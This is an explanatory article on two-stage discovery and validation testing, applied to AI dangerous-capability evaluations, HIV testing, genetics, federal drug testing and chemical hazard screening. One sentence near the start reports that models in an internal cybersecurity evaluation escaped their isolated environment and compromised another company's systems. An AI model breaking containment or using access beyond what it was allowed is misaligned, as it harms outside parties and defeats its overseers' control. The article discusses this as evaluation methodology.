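# Staged discovery and independent validation of dangerous capability claims

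## How two-stage testing works

Two-stage testing establishes a claim with two tests in sequence. The first, the discovery stage, is inexpensive and broad. It screens many candidates and flags those that might be real. Testers accept many false alarms at this stage so that they miss few real cases. The second, the validation stage, is slower and stricter. It tests only the flagged candidates and determines whether each claim stands. Health services diagnose HIV this way, and geneticists searching for disease genes, toxicologists and workplace drug-testing laboratories use versions of the method. AI developers now use similar arrangements to find out whether a new model can do something dangerous.

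The second test is worth running only if it does not repeat the first test's errors. Testers therefore prefer an orthogonal method, one that relies on a different physical or logical principle, because a source of error in the first test is then unlikely to affect the second.

### Dangerous capability claims

A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do, or help a person do, that could cause severe harm, such as attacking a computer network. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, also requires that the capability weaken an obstacle between a particular actor and a credible route to harm. On that definition, a high test score is only part of a claim, because a model may explain uranium enrichment very well to someone who still has no centrifuges. A complete claim specifies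 the harmful outcome, the actor, what the actor already has, the obstacle the model lowers, and the uplift, which is how much the actor gains over existing tools. CSIS would also include the remaining physical barriers and any benefit to defenders.

Dangerous capability claims are hard to establish. Real cases are rare among the combinations of model, actor and task that someone might test, and this rarity alone is enough to make most first alarms false. Good tests are also expensive because they need experts, laboratories or a cyber range (a simulated computer network for safely testing a model's ability to attack). Containment sometimes fails during these tests. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. Both missed capabilities and false alarms can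 do serious harm. If a test misses a capability, a developer may release a model without the safeguards it needs. A false alarm can keep a useful tool from defenders, tie up scarce security staff, and give people a reason to discount the next warning.

A missed capability is also harder to notice than a false alarm. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations set a lower bound on what a model can do, never an upper one. Completing a task shows that the model can do at least that much, but a failure may only reflect weak elicitation, meaning that the evaluators didn't draw out the model's best performance. Their example is a benchmark on buffer overflows, flaws in which a program writes past the memory set aside for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of them. When another team gave the same model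 better surrounding software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts. Weak elicitation can therefore make a test miss a capability without any sign of this in the results.

A model's success on a test can also mislead, because test tasks stand in for real ones. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model's score on a standard set of questions predicts its score on similar questions, but is much less informative about its performance in the world. The validation stage therefore also has to check whether the model can do the real tasks.

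### The protocol

A two-stage protocol has four parts.

1. Testers run a broad first test on every candidate. A candidate can be a blood sample, a genetic variant, a suspected software flaw, or a claim that a certain model helps a certain kind of person with a certain task.
2. They apply a rule for what goes forward, usually a cutoff on the first test's score. A low cutoff costs money at the next stage, and a high one loses real cases for good. AI developers write thresholds of a similar kind into their safety policies.
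3. They run a second test on whatever went forward, with a method and a pass mark that they fixed before seeing any of its results. Otherwise they can adjust either one until the claim passes.
4. They apply a rule for disagreement, also fixed beforehand. In this design a disagreement always has the same form: the first test flagged something and the second did not confirm it.

When the two tests disagree, the simplest rule is to accept the second result. Another is to use a tiebreaker, which a World Health Organization information note on HIV testing (WHO, 2023) defines as a third test that settles the diagnosis when the first two conflict.

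### Error rates and a worked example

Four quantities describe how such a protocol performs. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a test flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. The base rate is the share of real cases among everything tested. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged items that are real, and it is usually the number a decision-maker wants. It depends on the base rate as well as on the test's sensitivity and specificity.

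Suppose that 20 of 1,000 candidates are real. The first test has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, so it flags 19 of the 20 real ones and 98 of the 980 others. The second test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and its errors are independent of the first test's.

| | Real | Not real | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Flagged at discovery | 19 | 98 | 16% |
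| Confirmed at validation | about 17 | about 1 | 95% |

Five out of six of the first test's alarms are false, even though it wrongly flags only 10% of non-cases. Non-cases are so much more common than real cases that these false alarms outnumber the correct ones. Of the results still flagged after the second test, 95% are real.

Each positive result multiplies the odds that a candidate is real. Before testing, those odds are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The first test flags 95% of real cases and 10% of the others, so a flag multiplies the odds by 9.5. The second test passes 90% of real cases and 1% of the others, so a pass multiplies them by 90. Together, the two results multiply the odds by 855, which turns 1 to 49 into about 17 to 1.

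Multiplying the two factors is valid only if the tests' errors are independent, meaning that, given the true state, a mistake by one test makes a mistake by the other no more likely. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, a modelling study of COVID-19 testing, states this assumption explicitly and then relaxes it. If the same thing causes errors in both tests, the second test will confirm more than one of those 98 false alarms.

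Using two tests in series raises fewer false alarms than either test alone, but it also misses more real cases. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on tests for neglected tropical diseases, gives the general formulas. Overall sensitivity is the product of the two sensitivities, here 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, so the pair misses about three of the 20 real cases. Overall specificity is the first test's specificity plus the share of non-cases that the first test wrongly flags and the second correctly clears, here 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.99, or 99.9%.

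One of those three never reached the second stage, so improving the second test could not recover it. If the first test catches only half the real cases, the protocol can find at most half. Testers can partly check for this by also sending a random sample of the unflagged candidates to the second test. If the first test had missed 10 of the 20 real cases, a sample of 100 unflagged candidates would contain at least one of them about 70% of the time. Finding one would not recover the other nine, but it would show the testers that their first test was missing real cases.

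The cheap first test saves money and contributes evidence of its own. Running the better test on everything would be simpler, but it would take 1,000 expensive tests instead of the two-stage design's 117. It would produce 18 real finds and roughly 10 false ones, so only 65% of the confirmed claims would be real.

Two positive results can still be unreliable when real cases are rare. With 2 real cases among the 1,000 instead of 20, the same two tests have a positive predictive value of about 63%. HIV programmes faced this problem as untreated infection became rarer among the people they tested. WHO notes that the predictive value of two consecutive positive tests drops considerably once fewer than 5% of people test positive. A WHO policy brief (2019) recommended three consecutive positive tests for countries with a national prevalence below 5%, to keep the predictive value at 99% or more.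 With 2 real cases among the 1,000, a third independent test as good as the second would raise the predictive value above 99% but cut overall sensitivity to 77%.

A third test can instead serve as a tiebreaker, used only for candidates on which the first two tests disagree, with its result taken as final. This recovers most of the two real cases that the second test wrongly rejected, bringing overall sensitivity back to 94%. It also admits about one more false claim, so the share of accepted claims that are real falls from 95% to 91%. If the third test has only 90% specificity, that share falls to about 64%. A tiebreaker makes sense when missing a real case is worse than accepting a false claim, but only if the third test is good.

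### The winner's curse

The results that led to a discovery are poor evidence for it. Every measurement is a true value plus some noise. When testers keep only the highest measurements, they select candidates with high true values but also candidates whose scores were raised by noise, so the selected results are too high on average. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* (Forde, Hemani and Ferguson, 2023) describes how it can arise from picking the top of a long ranking or from keeping whatever clears a strict threshold.

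The size of the effect follows from the normal curve. For a result that clears a threshold, the average overstatement is roughly

s × φ(d) / Φ(d)

where s is the standard error of the measurement, d is the distance from the threshold up to the true effect in standard errors (negative if the true effect lies below), and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. An effect whose true size sits exactly at the threshold passes half the time, and when it passes, the measurement overstates it by about 0.8 standard errors. If the true effect sits one standard error below, it passes about 16% of the time, and the overstatement grows to 1.5. Very large effects hardly suffer. The curse falls on borderline findings, which are the ones that most need confirming.

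Geneticists have measured the winner's curse on a large scale. A genome-wide association study compares many people's DNA at hundreds of thousands of positions to find variants associated with a disease or a trait such as height. In *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, Palmer and Pe'er (2017) collected 332 such papers on measurable traits. From the 100 that reported enough to analyse, they extracted 1,652 separate stretches of the genome that researchers had tried to confirm in a second sample. If the effects had been as large as the discovery samples suggested, about 91% should have replicated at the usual 5% significance level, but only 48% did. Correcting for the winner's curse lowered the predicted rate to 54%.

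Most of the remaining gap came from papers that overstated the size of their second sample or tried to replicate their findings in people of a different continental ancestry. In the 39 papers that did neither, Palmer and Pe'er predicted 458 replications and found 457. Many of the failed replications were therefore not evidence of a false discovery, because the second sample was often too small to detect the true effect, which was smaller than the discovery estimate. Researchers who use the discovery estimate to plan a validation stage have the same problem.

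Statistical corrections can shrink an inflated estimate without a second sample. Forde and colleagues compared several and found mixed results, with the widely used ones tending to perform poorly. Such corrections cannot show whether the first measurement was wrong for a reason other than chance.

### Joint analysis in genetics

Most of the links between genes and traits that researchers reported before genome-wide studies failed to replicate, according to *Replication in Genome-Wide Association Studies* (Kraft, Zeggini and Ioannidis, 2009). Samples were small, and researchers used ordinary significance thresholds even though any given variant was very unlikely to be linked to the trait. Some also claimed a replication when they had found a signal at a different variant nearby, which will happen by chance when many variants are tested. Journals responded by demanding replication.

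The base rates are far lower than in the worked example. Kraft and colleagues illustrate this with a trait that involves about 100 of 10 million variants, so the odds that any one variant is involved are about 1 to 100,000. The evidence has to multiply those odds by about 300,000 to reach 3 to 1 in favour, compared with 855 in the worked example.

Studies on that scale used to be very expensive, so researchers measured every variant in part of their sample and then only the promising ones in the rest. *Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies* (Thomas, Casey and colleagues, 2009) puts the typical saving at about half. In one design it cites, 30% of the sample goes through the first stage, about 1,850 of 500,000 variants go on to the second, and the study costs 40% as much as an equally powerful single-stage study.

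Researchers usually treated the second stage as a replication and tested whether a variant was significant there on its own. *Joint analysis is more efficient than replication-based analysis* (Skol et al., 2006) showed that pooling the data from both stages almost always gives more statistical power, meaning a better chance of detecting a true effect, even though the pooled analysis needs a stricter threshold and even when the effect differs in size between the stages. Pooling gives more power because it uses how far a variant passed the first cutoff, while a separate replication uses only the fact that it passed.

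A joint analysis of both stages is mostly consistent with the rule that discovery evidence cannot confirm, because it corrects for selection by computing how often a variant with no effect would pass both stages and setting the threshold accordingly. It does not correct the estimated size of the effect. Palmer and Pe'er accept the gain in power but object that a pooled estimate still carries the upward bias of the first stage. They also argue that pooling raises the rate of false positives, which is harder to reconcile with the stricter threshold that Skol and colleagues' method requires.

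Joint analysis also does not protect against a flaw in the first sample. The most common worry is that the patients and the comparison group differ slightly in ancestry, which can make a variant common in one population look like a cause of the disease. Adding more data of the same kind repeats the mistake and makes the false result look more certain. Thomas, Casey and colleagues describe a design for cancer studies that avoids this problem by comparing patients with unrelated people in the first stage and with their own siblings or cousins in the second. Because relatives share their ancestry, the second comparison is orthogonal in the sense given earlier.

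Thomas, Casey and colleagues conclude that a two-stage design with joint analysis is an efficient way to make a discovery, but that an independent replication still has to follow. Kraft and colleagues are somewhat more lenient and would accept several genome-wide studies by different teams, in different populations and with different technologies, if the combined evidence is strong and consistent. They also say the standard of proof should depend on how the finding will be used. Expensive laboratory work on a variant calls for convincing evidence, while adding the variant to a risk score costs little and can be justified with less evidence.

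### Fixing the test in advance

New data do not help much if researchers can still choose how to analyse them. They can try one analysis after another until the result turns significant, which is known as p-hacking. The standard remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypothesis and analysis plan before they collect the data, when they cannot yet know which analysis would give a significant result.

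Because a large language model (an AI system that generates text) is always available, a researcher can reword the prompt and rerun it until the model gives the desired answers. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose to prevent this by having researchers commit to testing on a model that nobody has yet. The researcher finalizes the procedure using current models, publishes it with precise criteria for which future models qualify, and then runs it unchanged on the first model that meets those criteria.

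The team tried this on two tasks in which any effect had to be false. In one, models judged whether AI had written 100 peer reviews from 2020, before language models were widely available. In the other, models saw 100 pairs of consecutive days from a food diary and judged which day in each pair was lower in calories. The later day was lower in about half the pairs. The team used 11 combinations of prompt and settings, and counted a false effect whenever a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the later day at least 53% of the time.

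Across 20 models from four developers, 17 of 23 false effects in the first task and 32 of 44 in the second disappeared on the next model. The team also followed its own rule, preregistering on 25 March 2026, six days before the release of the first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20. Of the seven false effects found on the preceding model, six did not appear on Grok 4.20. The protocol did not seem to suppress real effects. When the team built true differences into the diary data, they appeared on the next model about as often as in a second run of the same model.

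A fair coin lands heads at least 53 times in 100 tosses in about 31% of runs, so an effect that came from chance would vanish on a fresh run about 69% of the time. The observed rate in the diary task was 73%. The low bar was deliberate, and the paper notes that a conventional test would have required 59%. With the bar this low, the diary result is good evidence that a fresh run exposes lucky results, but weak evidence for the paper's further claim that a prompt which truly biases one model often fails to bias the next.

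The paper argues more convincingly against a simpler proposal, which is to wait and use a newer model without committing to anything in advance. Four of the six models released after the preregistration still produced a false effect under at least one of the 11 combinations, so a researcher who was free to search the combinations would have found one.

Dangerous capability claims need a variation on this idea. Evaluators cannot wait for a model's successor to test a claim about that model, so the fresh material has to be new tasks, new targets or new participants. Searching through many prompts is proper at the discovery stage, since that is how elicitation works. One verified break-in shows that a model can break in, however many attempts came before it. But the search biases the result when the claim concerns a rate, such as how often the model succeeds or how much uplift it gives, and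 the evaluators report the figure from their best configuration.

### Four kinds of independence

"Independent validation" can mean four things. The data are independent if the second stage uses people, samples or tasks that played no part in the first. The method is independent if the second test works on a different principle from the first. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing*, an article on medical screening, therefore recommends using a different test over repeating the same one. The people are independent if those who run the second test had no hand in the first result. The institution is independent if the organisation that employs them has no stake in the result.

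A study can have one of these without the others. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah changed the model but kept the same reviews, diaries and team. Palmer and Pe'er counted replications that used new samples but appeared in the same papers as the discoveries. They warn that outside teams might succeed far less often.

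## Workplace drug testing: antibody screen, then mass spectrometry

Most workers who take a drug test have not used the drug, and they can lose a job over a false positive. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has set the testing rules for federal agencies since 1988. HHS's *Mandatory Guidelines for Federal Workplace Drug Testing Programs* (2023) contain the current rules for urine testing. Agencies test about 275,000 urine specimens a year. Laboratories screen every specimen with an inexpensive test, usually an antibody test, and then retest the positives with mass spectrometry, which works on a different principle.

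### How the two tests work

The usual first test is an immunoassay, which uses antibodies, proteins that bind to molecules of a particular shape. In a common version, the laboratory mixes the urine with antibodies and a labelled copy of the drug. Any drug in the urine competes with the labelled copy for the antibodies, so the more drug there is, the less of the labelled copy binds. Within minutes, a machine measures how much of the labelled copy has bound.

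An antibody attaches to only part of a molecule, so it can also bind other molecules that share that part. This cross-reactivity is often useful because one antibody can detect both amphetamine and methamphetamine. For such pairs, HHS requires laboratories to run a separate test for each drug unless the test for the first reacts to the second at least 80% as strongly. But cross-reactivity is also the main source of false positives. For example, the antidepressant bupropion and the decongestant pseudoephedrine can each trigger some amphetamine screens.

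The second test has two steps. In chromatography, the specimen passes through a long, thin column, and different molecules take different times to come out. A mass spectrometer then gives the molecules an electric charge, breaks them into fragments and measures the fragments' masses. The laboratory compares the travel time and the pattern of fragments with those of a pure sample of the drug.

Bupropion triggers the antibody because part of its molecule resembles amphetamine. The second test distinguishes the two because bupropion leaves the column at a different time and breaks into different fragments. The weight-loss drug phentermine is harder to distinguish from methamphetamine because they have the same chemical formula and therefore the same mass, but they still leave the column at different times and break into different fragments.

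Standard mass spectrometry cannot distinguish the two mirror-image forms of methamphetamine. They have the same mass and fragments, and an ordinary column does not separate them. Some nasal decongestants contain the weaker form, so HHS lets laboratories run an additional test that separates the two.

HHS also allows a laboratory to run a second screen with a different specificity, to rule out cross-reacting compounds before the confirmatory test. A second antibody helps somewhat, but a molecule similar enough to the drug to bind one antibody may well bind another. HHS still requires mass spectrometry or an equivalent before a laboratory can report a positive.

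### The federal procedure

1. The donor provides at least 45 mL of urine. The collector pours at least 30 mL into bottle A and at least 15 mL into bottle B, and seals both in front of the donor.
2. A certified laboratory takes a portion from bottle A and runs the initial test. If every drug is below its initial cutoff and the specimen appears genuine, the laboratory reports a negative result and the process ends.
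3. If a drug reaches its initial cutoff, the laboratory takes a fresh portion from bottle A and runs the confirmatory test. It reports a positive only if this result also reaches the confirmatory cutoff.
4. A physician called a medical review officer contacts the donor. If the donor can document a legitimate medical explanation, such as a valid prescription, the officer reports the result as negative.
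5. The donor can ask for a second certified laboratory to test bottle B. If that laboratory cannot corroborate the result, the officer cancels the test.

Taking a fresh portion from the original bottle for the second test gives the laboratory a chance to avoid repeating a mistake made in the first. A technician may have mislabeled a tube, or residue from one specimen may have contaminated the next one in the machine.

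A physician serving as review officer checks the result, because mass spectrometry can establish that a specimen contains amphetamine but not whether a doctor prescribed it. HHS bars the review officer from working for the laboratory or having any financial interest in it. But HHS acknowledged in 2023 that it had no system-wide way to identify officers who departed from the rules. It now requires all review officers to report, twice a year, every positive laboratory result they changed to negative, with the reason.

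A second laboratory carries out any test of Bottle B, the split specimen, and transport regulators do not allow testing without such a laboratory. The US Department of Transportation (DOT), whose rules cover truck drivers among others, authorized oral fluid testing in 2023. The Trucker's *FDA action clears major hurdle for DOT oral fluid drug testing* reports that, as of October 2026, employers still cannot use it because HHS must first certify two laboratories, one for the primary specimen and one for the split.

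HHS also requires a different method when a laboratory suspects tampering. Some donors add chemicals such as nitrite to their urine to destroy the drug or disrupt the test. To report a specimen as adulterated with nitrite, a laboratory must follow an initial colour test with a different kind of test, such as ion chromatography. If it only repeats the colour test on a second portion, it can report the specimen only as "invalid". Without a medical explanation, an adulterated specimen counts as a refusal to take the test, while an invalid one leads to a new collection under direct observation.

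Creatinine, a waste product in normal urine, is an exception. A laboratory may measure it twice with the same colour test when it suspects that the donor handed over something other than their own urine. But the laboratory can report a substitution only if creatinine is low and the specimen's density, measured with an optical instrument, is outside the human range.

### Why the two cutoffs differ

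HHS's *Mandatory Guidelines for Federal Workplace Drug Testing Programs* (2026), a notice from March 2026, kept the existing cutoffs in force. Three of them, in nanograms per millilitre of urine, are:

| Drug | Initial cutoff | Confirmatory cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Marijuana (main metabolite) | 50 | 15 |
| Cocaine (main metabolite) | 150 | 100 |
| Morphine | 2,000 | 4,000 |

The body breaks down the active ingredient of marijuana into several related substances, called metabolites. The antibody binds more than one of them, so its reading is a rough total. The mass spectrometer measures only the main metabolite and therefore gives a lower figure for the same urine. A confirmatory cutoff of 50 would reject many specimens that the first test had correctly flagged.

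One of HHS's footnotes supports this explanation, because it removes the gap between the two cutoffs when the first test is as specific as the second. Laboratories may use something other than an immunoassay for the initial test, but if the alternative measures only the main metabolite of marijuana or cocaine, HHS requires them to use the confirmatory cutoff for it, which is 15 for marijuana and 100 for cocaine.

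A lower second cutoff also allows for the winner's curse, since specimens that barely reach the initial cutoff tend to measure lower the second time.

Poppy seeds can leave morphine in urine, and a more specific test doesn't help because the molecule is the same whether it came from the seeds or a drug. A higher cutoff keeps more people who only ate the seeds from testing positive. In its 2023 revision, HHS raised the confirmatory cutoff from 2,000 to 4,000 ng/mL and stopped requiring review officers to find clinical evidence of illegal opioid use. Officers may not accept food as an explanation for a positive result, so people who only ate the seeds have to rely mostly on the cutoff for protection.

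A sample that screens positive but fails confirmation may still contain the drug, in an amount below the confirmation cutoff.

### The addition of fentanyl

HHS added the synthetic opioid fentanyl to its panel from 7 July 2025. In the notice announcing the change, *Mandatory Guidelines for Federal Workplace Drug Testing Programs* (2025), HHS explained that it had decided against adding fentanyl a decade earlier because the drug then mostly reached users mixed with heroin, and the panel already included a heroin metabolite. Dealers have since increasingly sold fentanyl on its own, so a test for heroin would miss many fentanyl users.

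The body turns fentanyl into norfentanyl, which is usually present in urine at several times the concentration of fentanyl. HHS first proposed to screen for both, but commenters pointed out that no immunoassay on the market cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reacted to both strongly enough to meet the usual 80% requirement. HHS instead chose an initial test for fentanyl with a cutoff of 1 nanogram per millilitre, and required the antibody to react at least 5% as strongly to norfentanyl as to fentanyl. The confirmatory test measures both substances, each with a cutoff of 1 nanogram per millilitre.

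This compromise means the first screen can miss specimens that would be confirmed positive. At 5% cross-reactivity, norfentanyl adds only about a twentieth of its concentration to the first reading. A specimen with 0.3 nanograms of fentanyl and 10 of norfentanyl would give a reading of about 0.8 and screen negative, although it contains ten times the norfentanyl needed for a confirmed positive. HHS cites a study of chronic pain patients in which testing for norfentanyl as well as fentanyl found 42% more positive specimens than testing for fentanyl alone. This shows that the problem is more than theoretical, but the figure does not measure how many specimens the federal screen misses, because some of the additional ones would still screen positive with the 5% antibody.

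The federal change does not yet apply to truck drivers. DOT's *Procedures for Transportation Workplace Drug and Alcohol Testing Programs* proposes the same addition, but the proposal was still not final on 9 September 2026, according to *The Fentanyl Crisis Hits the Workplace* (2026) by DISA, a company that sells testing services.

In the fentanyl notice, HHS also estimated the cost of the initial test at $0.23 to $5.00 per specimen and the confirmatory test at $8 to $25. Because so few specimens need the confirmatory test, it adds only 1.5 to 12.5 cents per specimen that an agency submits.

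### How many positive screens fail

Heltsley, DePriest and colleagues (2011), whose results HHS summarizes, tested oral fluid from 6,441 patients being treated for pain. A fentanyl immunoassay flagged 443 specimens, and mass spectrometry confirmed 436 of them, leaving seven (1.6%) unconfirmed.

That result depends heavily on who took the test, so it does not show that the second stage is unnecessary. Doctors prescribe fentanyl for severe pain, so the drug was far more common among these patients than it is among federal employees. HHS expects 0.27% to 0.37% of urine specimens from the federal workforce to screen positive for fentanyl and 0.1% to 0.3% to be confirmed positive.

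The seven failures came from about 6,000 patients without a confirmed positive, a false alarm rate of roughly 0.12%. If the same rate applied to 100,000 federal specimens, 200 of which contained fentanyl, the screen would flag those 200 and about 116 others, so more than a third of its positives would be false. It would flag 0.32% of all specimens, which is in the middle of HHS's range. The agreement is only suggestive, because the study used oral fluid and the federal estimate is for urine. Still, a screen whose positives were correct 98% of the time among pain patients could easily have less than two-thirds of them correct in an ordinary workforce.

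The base rate can also change quickly. National Law Review's *Workplace Drug Tests Show Spike in Cannabis and Cocaine Use* reports that the fentanyl positivity rate at Quest Diagnostics, a large testing company, fell from 0.55% in 2024 to 0.28% in 2025. If the false alarm rate stayed at 0.12%, that decline would raise the share of positive screens that are false from about 17% to about 29%.

### Roadside tests without a second stage

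American police officers often test suspected drugs by dropping a little of the material into a pouch of chemicals and looking for a colour change. The usual cocaine kit contains cobalt thiocyanate, which turns blue with cocaine but can also turn blue with legal substances, including the anaesthetic lidocaine and the allergy medicine diphenhydramine. This weakness is much like an antibody's cross-reactivity, and a crime laboratory with a mass spectrometer can correct the error. But the arrest comes first, and a defendant may plead guilty before any laboratory examines the evidence.

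In *Guilty Until Proven Innocent* (2024), the Quattrone Center, a criminal justice research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated that about 773,000 drug arrests a year involve such kits, roughly half of all drug arrests in the country. It estimated that about 30,000 of these arrests involved people who had no illegal drug. The Center surveyed agencies across the country about how widely police use the kits, then combined the results with arrest numbers and an error rate.

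The error rate is the weakest part of the estimate. The two figures imply that about 4% of arrests involving a kit are based on a false positive. A true share of 2% would mean about 15,000 wrongful arrests, and 8% would mean about 62,000. Nobody has good national data on the rate, partly because cases that end in an early guilty plea may never reach a laboratory. It is also unclear how many of these people the police would have arrested without the kit. The estimate is good evidence that the problem is large, but the figure of 30,000 could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

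### Errors that neither test can catch

Both federal tests measure what is in the bottle. If a collector puts the wrong label on a specimen, the immunoassay and the mass spectrometer will both correctly detect a drug that someone else took. Contamination during collection has the same effect. Bottle B can't reveal either error, because the collector fills both bottles from the same container. It can only expose mistakes made after the collector divides the urine.

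HHS therefore has separate rules for collection. A collector may deal with only one donor at a time, and only the two of them may handle the open specimen. From then on, everyone in the laboratory who handles the specimen must sign for it.

Donors can also defeat both tests by handing over someone else's clean urine. The Trucker's *FDA finalizes oral fluid drug testing following ATA advocacy* quotes the American Trucking Associations (ATA), which cites an analysis of Quest data showing that substituted specimens from federally regulated workers rose by more than 370% between 2022 and 2023. The ATA, which campaigns for alternatives to urine testing, gives no starting number, so the number of substitutions may still be small. The count includes only the substitutions that laboratories detected. Laboratories can detect tap water by measuring creatinine and density, but another person's urine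 would normally pass. Having a collector watch the donor provide the specimen is a better defence than further chemical tests.

False negatives are harder to study than false positives because laboratories do not normally confirm a negative screen. HHS estimates that more than 99.6% of federal specimens will screen negative for fentanyl. None of these will go on to the confirmatory fentanyl test, so it will be impossible to tell from the laboratory's ordinary records how many users the antibody missed.

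HHS has two partial remedies. One is for agencies to send laboratories blind samples, which look like ordinary specimens but whose contents the agency knows. A laboratory that reports a drug-positive blind sample as negative has made a measurable mistake. When a drug is rare, blind samples can make up a sizeable share of all the positives. No more than 0.002% of specimens tested positive for MDMA (ecstasy) in 2021–2023, and HHS believes over a quarter of those positives were probably blind samples.

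The other remedy is to retest real specimens. Before adding fentanyl to the drug testing panel, HHS had laboratories retest de-identified federal urine specimens for fentanyl and norfentanyl. In one study of specimens that had screened positive for opiates, laboratories found norfentanyl 36% more often than the heroin metabolite already on the panel. Routine testing could not have found this, because neither stage tested for fentanyl.

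## Chemical hazard screening: many fast assays, then tests by other means

Toxicologists have to look for many kinds of harm in a huge number of chemicals, most of them not closely studied, whereas workplace laboratories test many specimens for a few known drugs. Kleinstreuer, Ceger and colleagues (2015), in *A Curated Database of Rodent Uterotrophic Bioactivity*, put the number of untested chemicals in commerce at more than 80,000. Animal studies are too slow and expensive for so many chemicals, so toxicologists first test them on cells or proteins and reserve animal tests for those that look active.

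The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a programme of this kind called ToxCast, and several federal agencies jointly run another, Tox21. According to EPA's *Use of New Approach Methodologies*, the tests use plastic plates with up to 1,536 small wells, each containing living cells or a purified protein. Robots add the chemicals, and detectors register changes such as a glow. In one such project, described in *Profiling of the Tox21 10K compound library for agonists and antagonists*, Huang, Sakamuru and colleagues (2014) screened about 10,000 compounds for effects on the oestrogen receptor, a protein that switches on certain genes when oestrogen binds to it.

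Regulators care about this receptor because a 1996 law requires EPA to find out which pesticides interfere with hormones. EPA's Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program has two tiers. Tier 1 consists of 11 tests, five on cells or proteins and six on animals. Chemicals that appear to interact with a hormone system go on to Tier 2, in which researchers look for harm over several generations of animals. *Screening Chemicals for Estrogen Receptor Bioactivity Using a Computational Model* (Browne, Judson and colleagues, 2015) reports that about 10,000 chemicals await screening and that EPA did not order its first Tier 1 tests, on 67 of them, until 2009.

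### One chemical from plate to animal

ToxCast put 1,812 chemicals, including kaempferol, a compound in many vegetables, through 18 fast assays of the oestrogen receptor. Three of the assays use the receptor protein without a cell. In these, a radioactive form of oestrogen is bound to the receptor, and a chemical that also binds there displaces it. Laboratories ran the primary screen for these three assays at a single concentration, 25 micromolar. A chemical went forward if it produced at least 30% activity or stood out clearly from the background (Judson, Magpantay and colleagues, 2015, *Integrated Model of Chemical Perturbations of a Biological Pathway*).

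Chemicals that passed then went through the same assay at a range of concentrations. A real effect should follow a smooth curve as the dose rises, unlike a random blip. The curve also gives the AC50, the concentration that produces half the maximum effect. This step removes chance errors but leaves any systematic ones, because the assay is the same.

A counter-screen is a test designed to detect a known artefact instead of the effect of interest. For ToxCast, the most important artefact is cell death, and up to 35 assays measure it.

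Orthogonal assays logically come next, although ToxCast ran them on the whole library. They measure other consequences of activating the receptor, such as whether two receptors pair up or whether breast cancer cells multiply. A computer model combines all the results into a score from 0 (no activity) to 1 (as active as natural oestrogen). Kaempferol scored 0.25, well above the threshold of 0.1, and older, slower laboratory tests had also classed it as a very weak activator.

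The last step was the uterotrophic test, in which researchers dose female rats or mice that make no oestrogen of their own because they are too young or have had their ovaries removed. After at least three days, they weigh the uterus, which grows in response to oestrogen. Three studies of kaempferol, at doses of up to 1,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, found no significant growth.

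Browne and colleagues therefore counted kaempferol as a false positive. That label is right for the claim that kaempferol acts as an oestrogen in a living rat, but several methods support the narrower claim that it activates the receptor in a dish. Perhaps the body breaks kaempferol down before enough of it reaches the uterus. By contrast, the industrial chemical 4-cumylphenol scored 0.38 and made the uterus grow in both animal studies, at doses as low as 20 milligrams per kilogram a day.

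Even a chemical that is positive in the animal test may not be harmful. EPA warns that a positive Tier 1 result shows only a potential to interact with a hormone system and does not mean the agency considers the chemical an endocrine disruptor.

### The luciferase artefact

Many cell assays use light to measure gene activity. To test whether a chemical activates the oestrogen receptor, for example, researchers give cells a gene for luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow, attached to a DNA switch that the receptor controls. If the chemical activates the receptor, the cells make luciferase. The researchers then add luciferin, the enzyme's fuel, and measure the light. Firefly luciferase is among the most popular detection systems in automated screening, but Yonchev and Bajorath (2020) note in *Inhibitor bias in luciferase-based luminescence assays* that chemicals which inhibit the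 enzyme are common.

An inhibitor should dim the light, and it often does, but it can also make the cells glow more brightly. Cells constantly make luciferase and break it down, so the amount they contain settles at

E = p / k

where p is the rate at which they make the enzyme and k is the fraction they break down each hour. Activating the receptor raises p. An inhibitor attached to the enzyme can protect it from breakdown, which lowers k. If k falls by half, the cells end up with twice as much luciferase, although the gene is no more active than before. The inhibitor still blocks some of the enzyme, so the light may not double, but it can increase enough to look like gene activation. *Profile of the GSK Published Protein Kinase Inhibitor Set* calls this an "insidious" effect.

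Repeating the assay reproduces the error, because the inhibitor protects the enzyme every time. Testing more doses may not help either. In *Small-Molecule Inhibitor Leads of Ribosome-Inactivating Proteins Developed Using the Doorstop Approach*, the compound R16b first raised and then lowered luciferase activity as its concentration increased from 0 to 10 micromolar. A laboratory that tested only the lower part of this range would see a steady rise with dose, as it would with a genuine activator.

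A counter-screen can directly detect compounds that inhibit luciferase, the enzyme that produces the assay's light. *Triterpenoid derivatives inhibit Gli-mediated transcription in human glioblastoma cell line* describes one from a search for compounds that reduce the activity of genes controlled by the protein Gli. Less light indicated less gene activity, so a luciferase inhibitor would have looked like a success. The researchers tested their two active compounds on purified luciferase and on cells that make luciferase constantly, regardless of Gli activity. Neither compound had a significant effect on luciferase at the concentrations that reduced Gli's activity. Resveratrol served as a positive control for luciferase inhibition.

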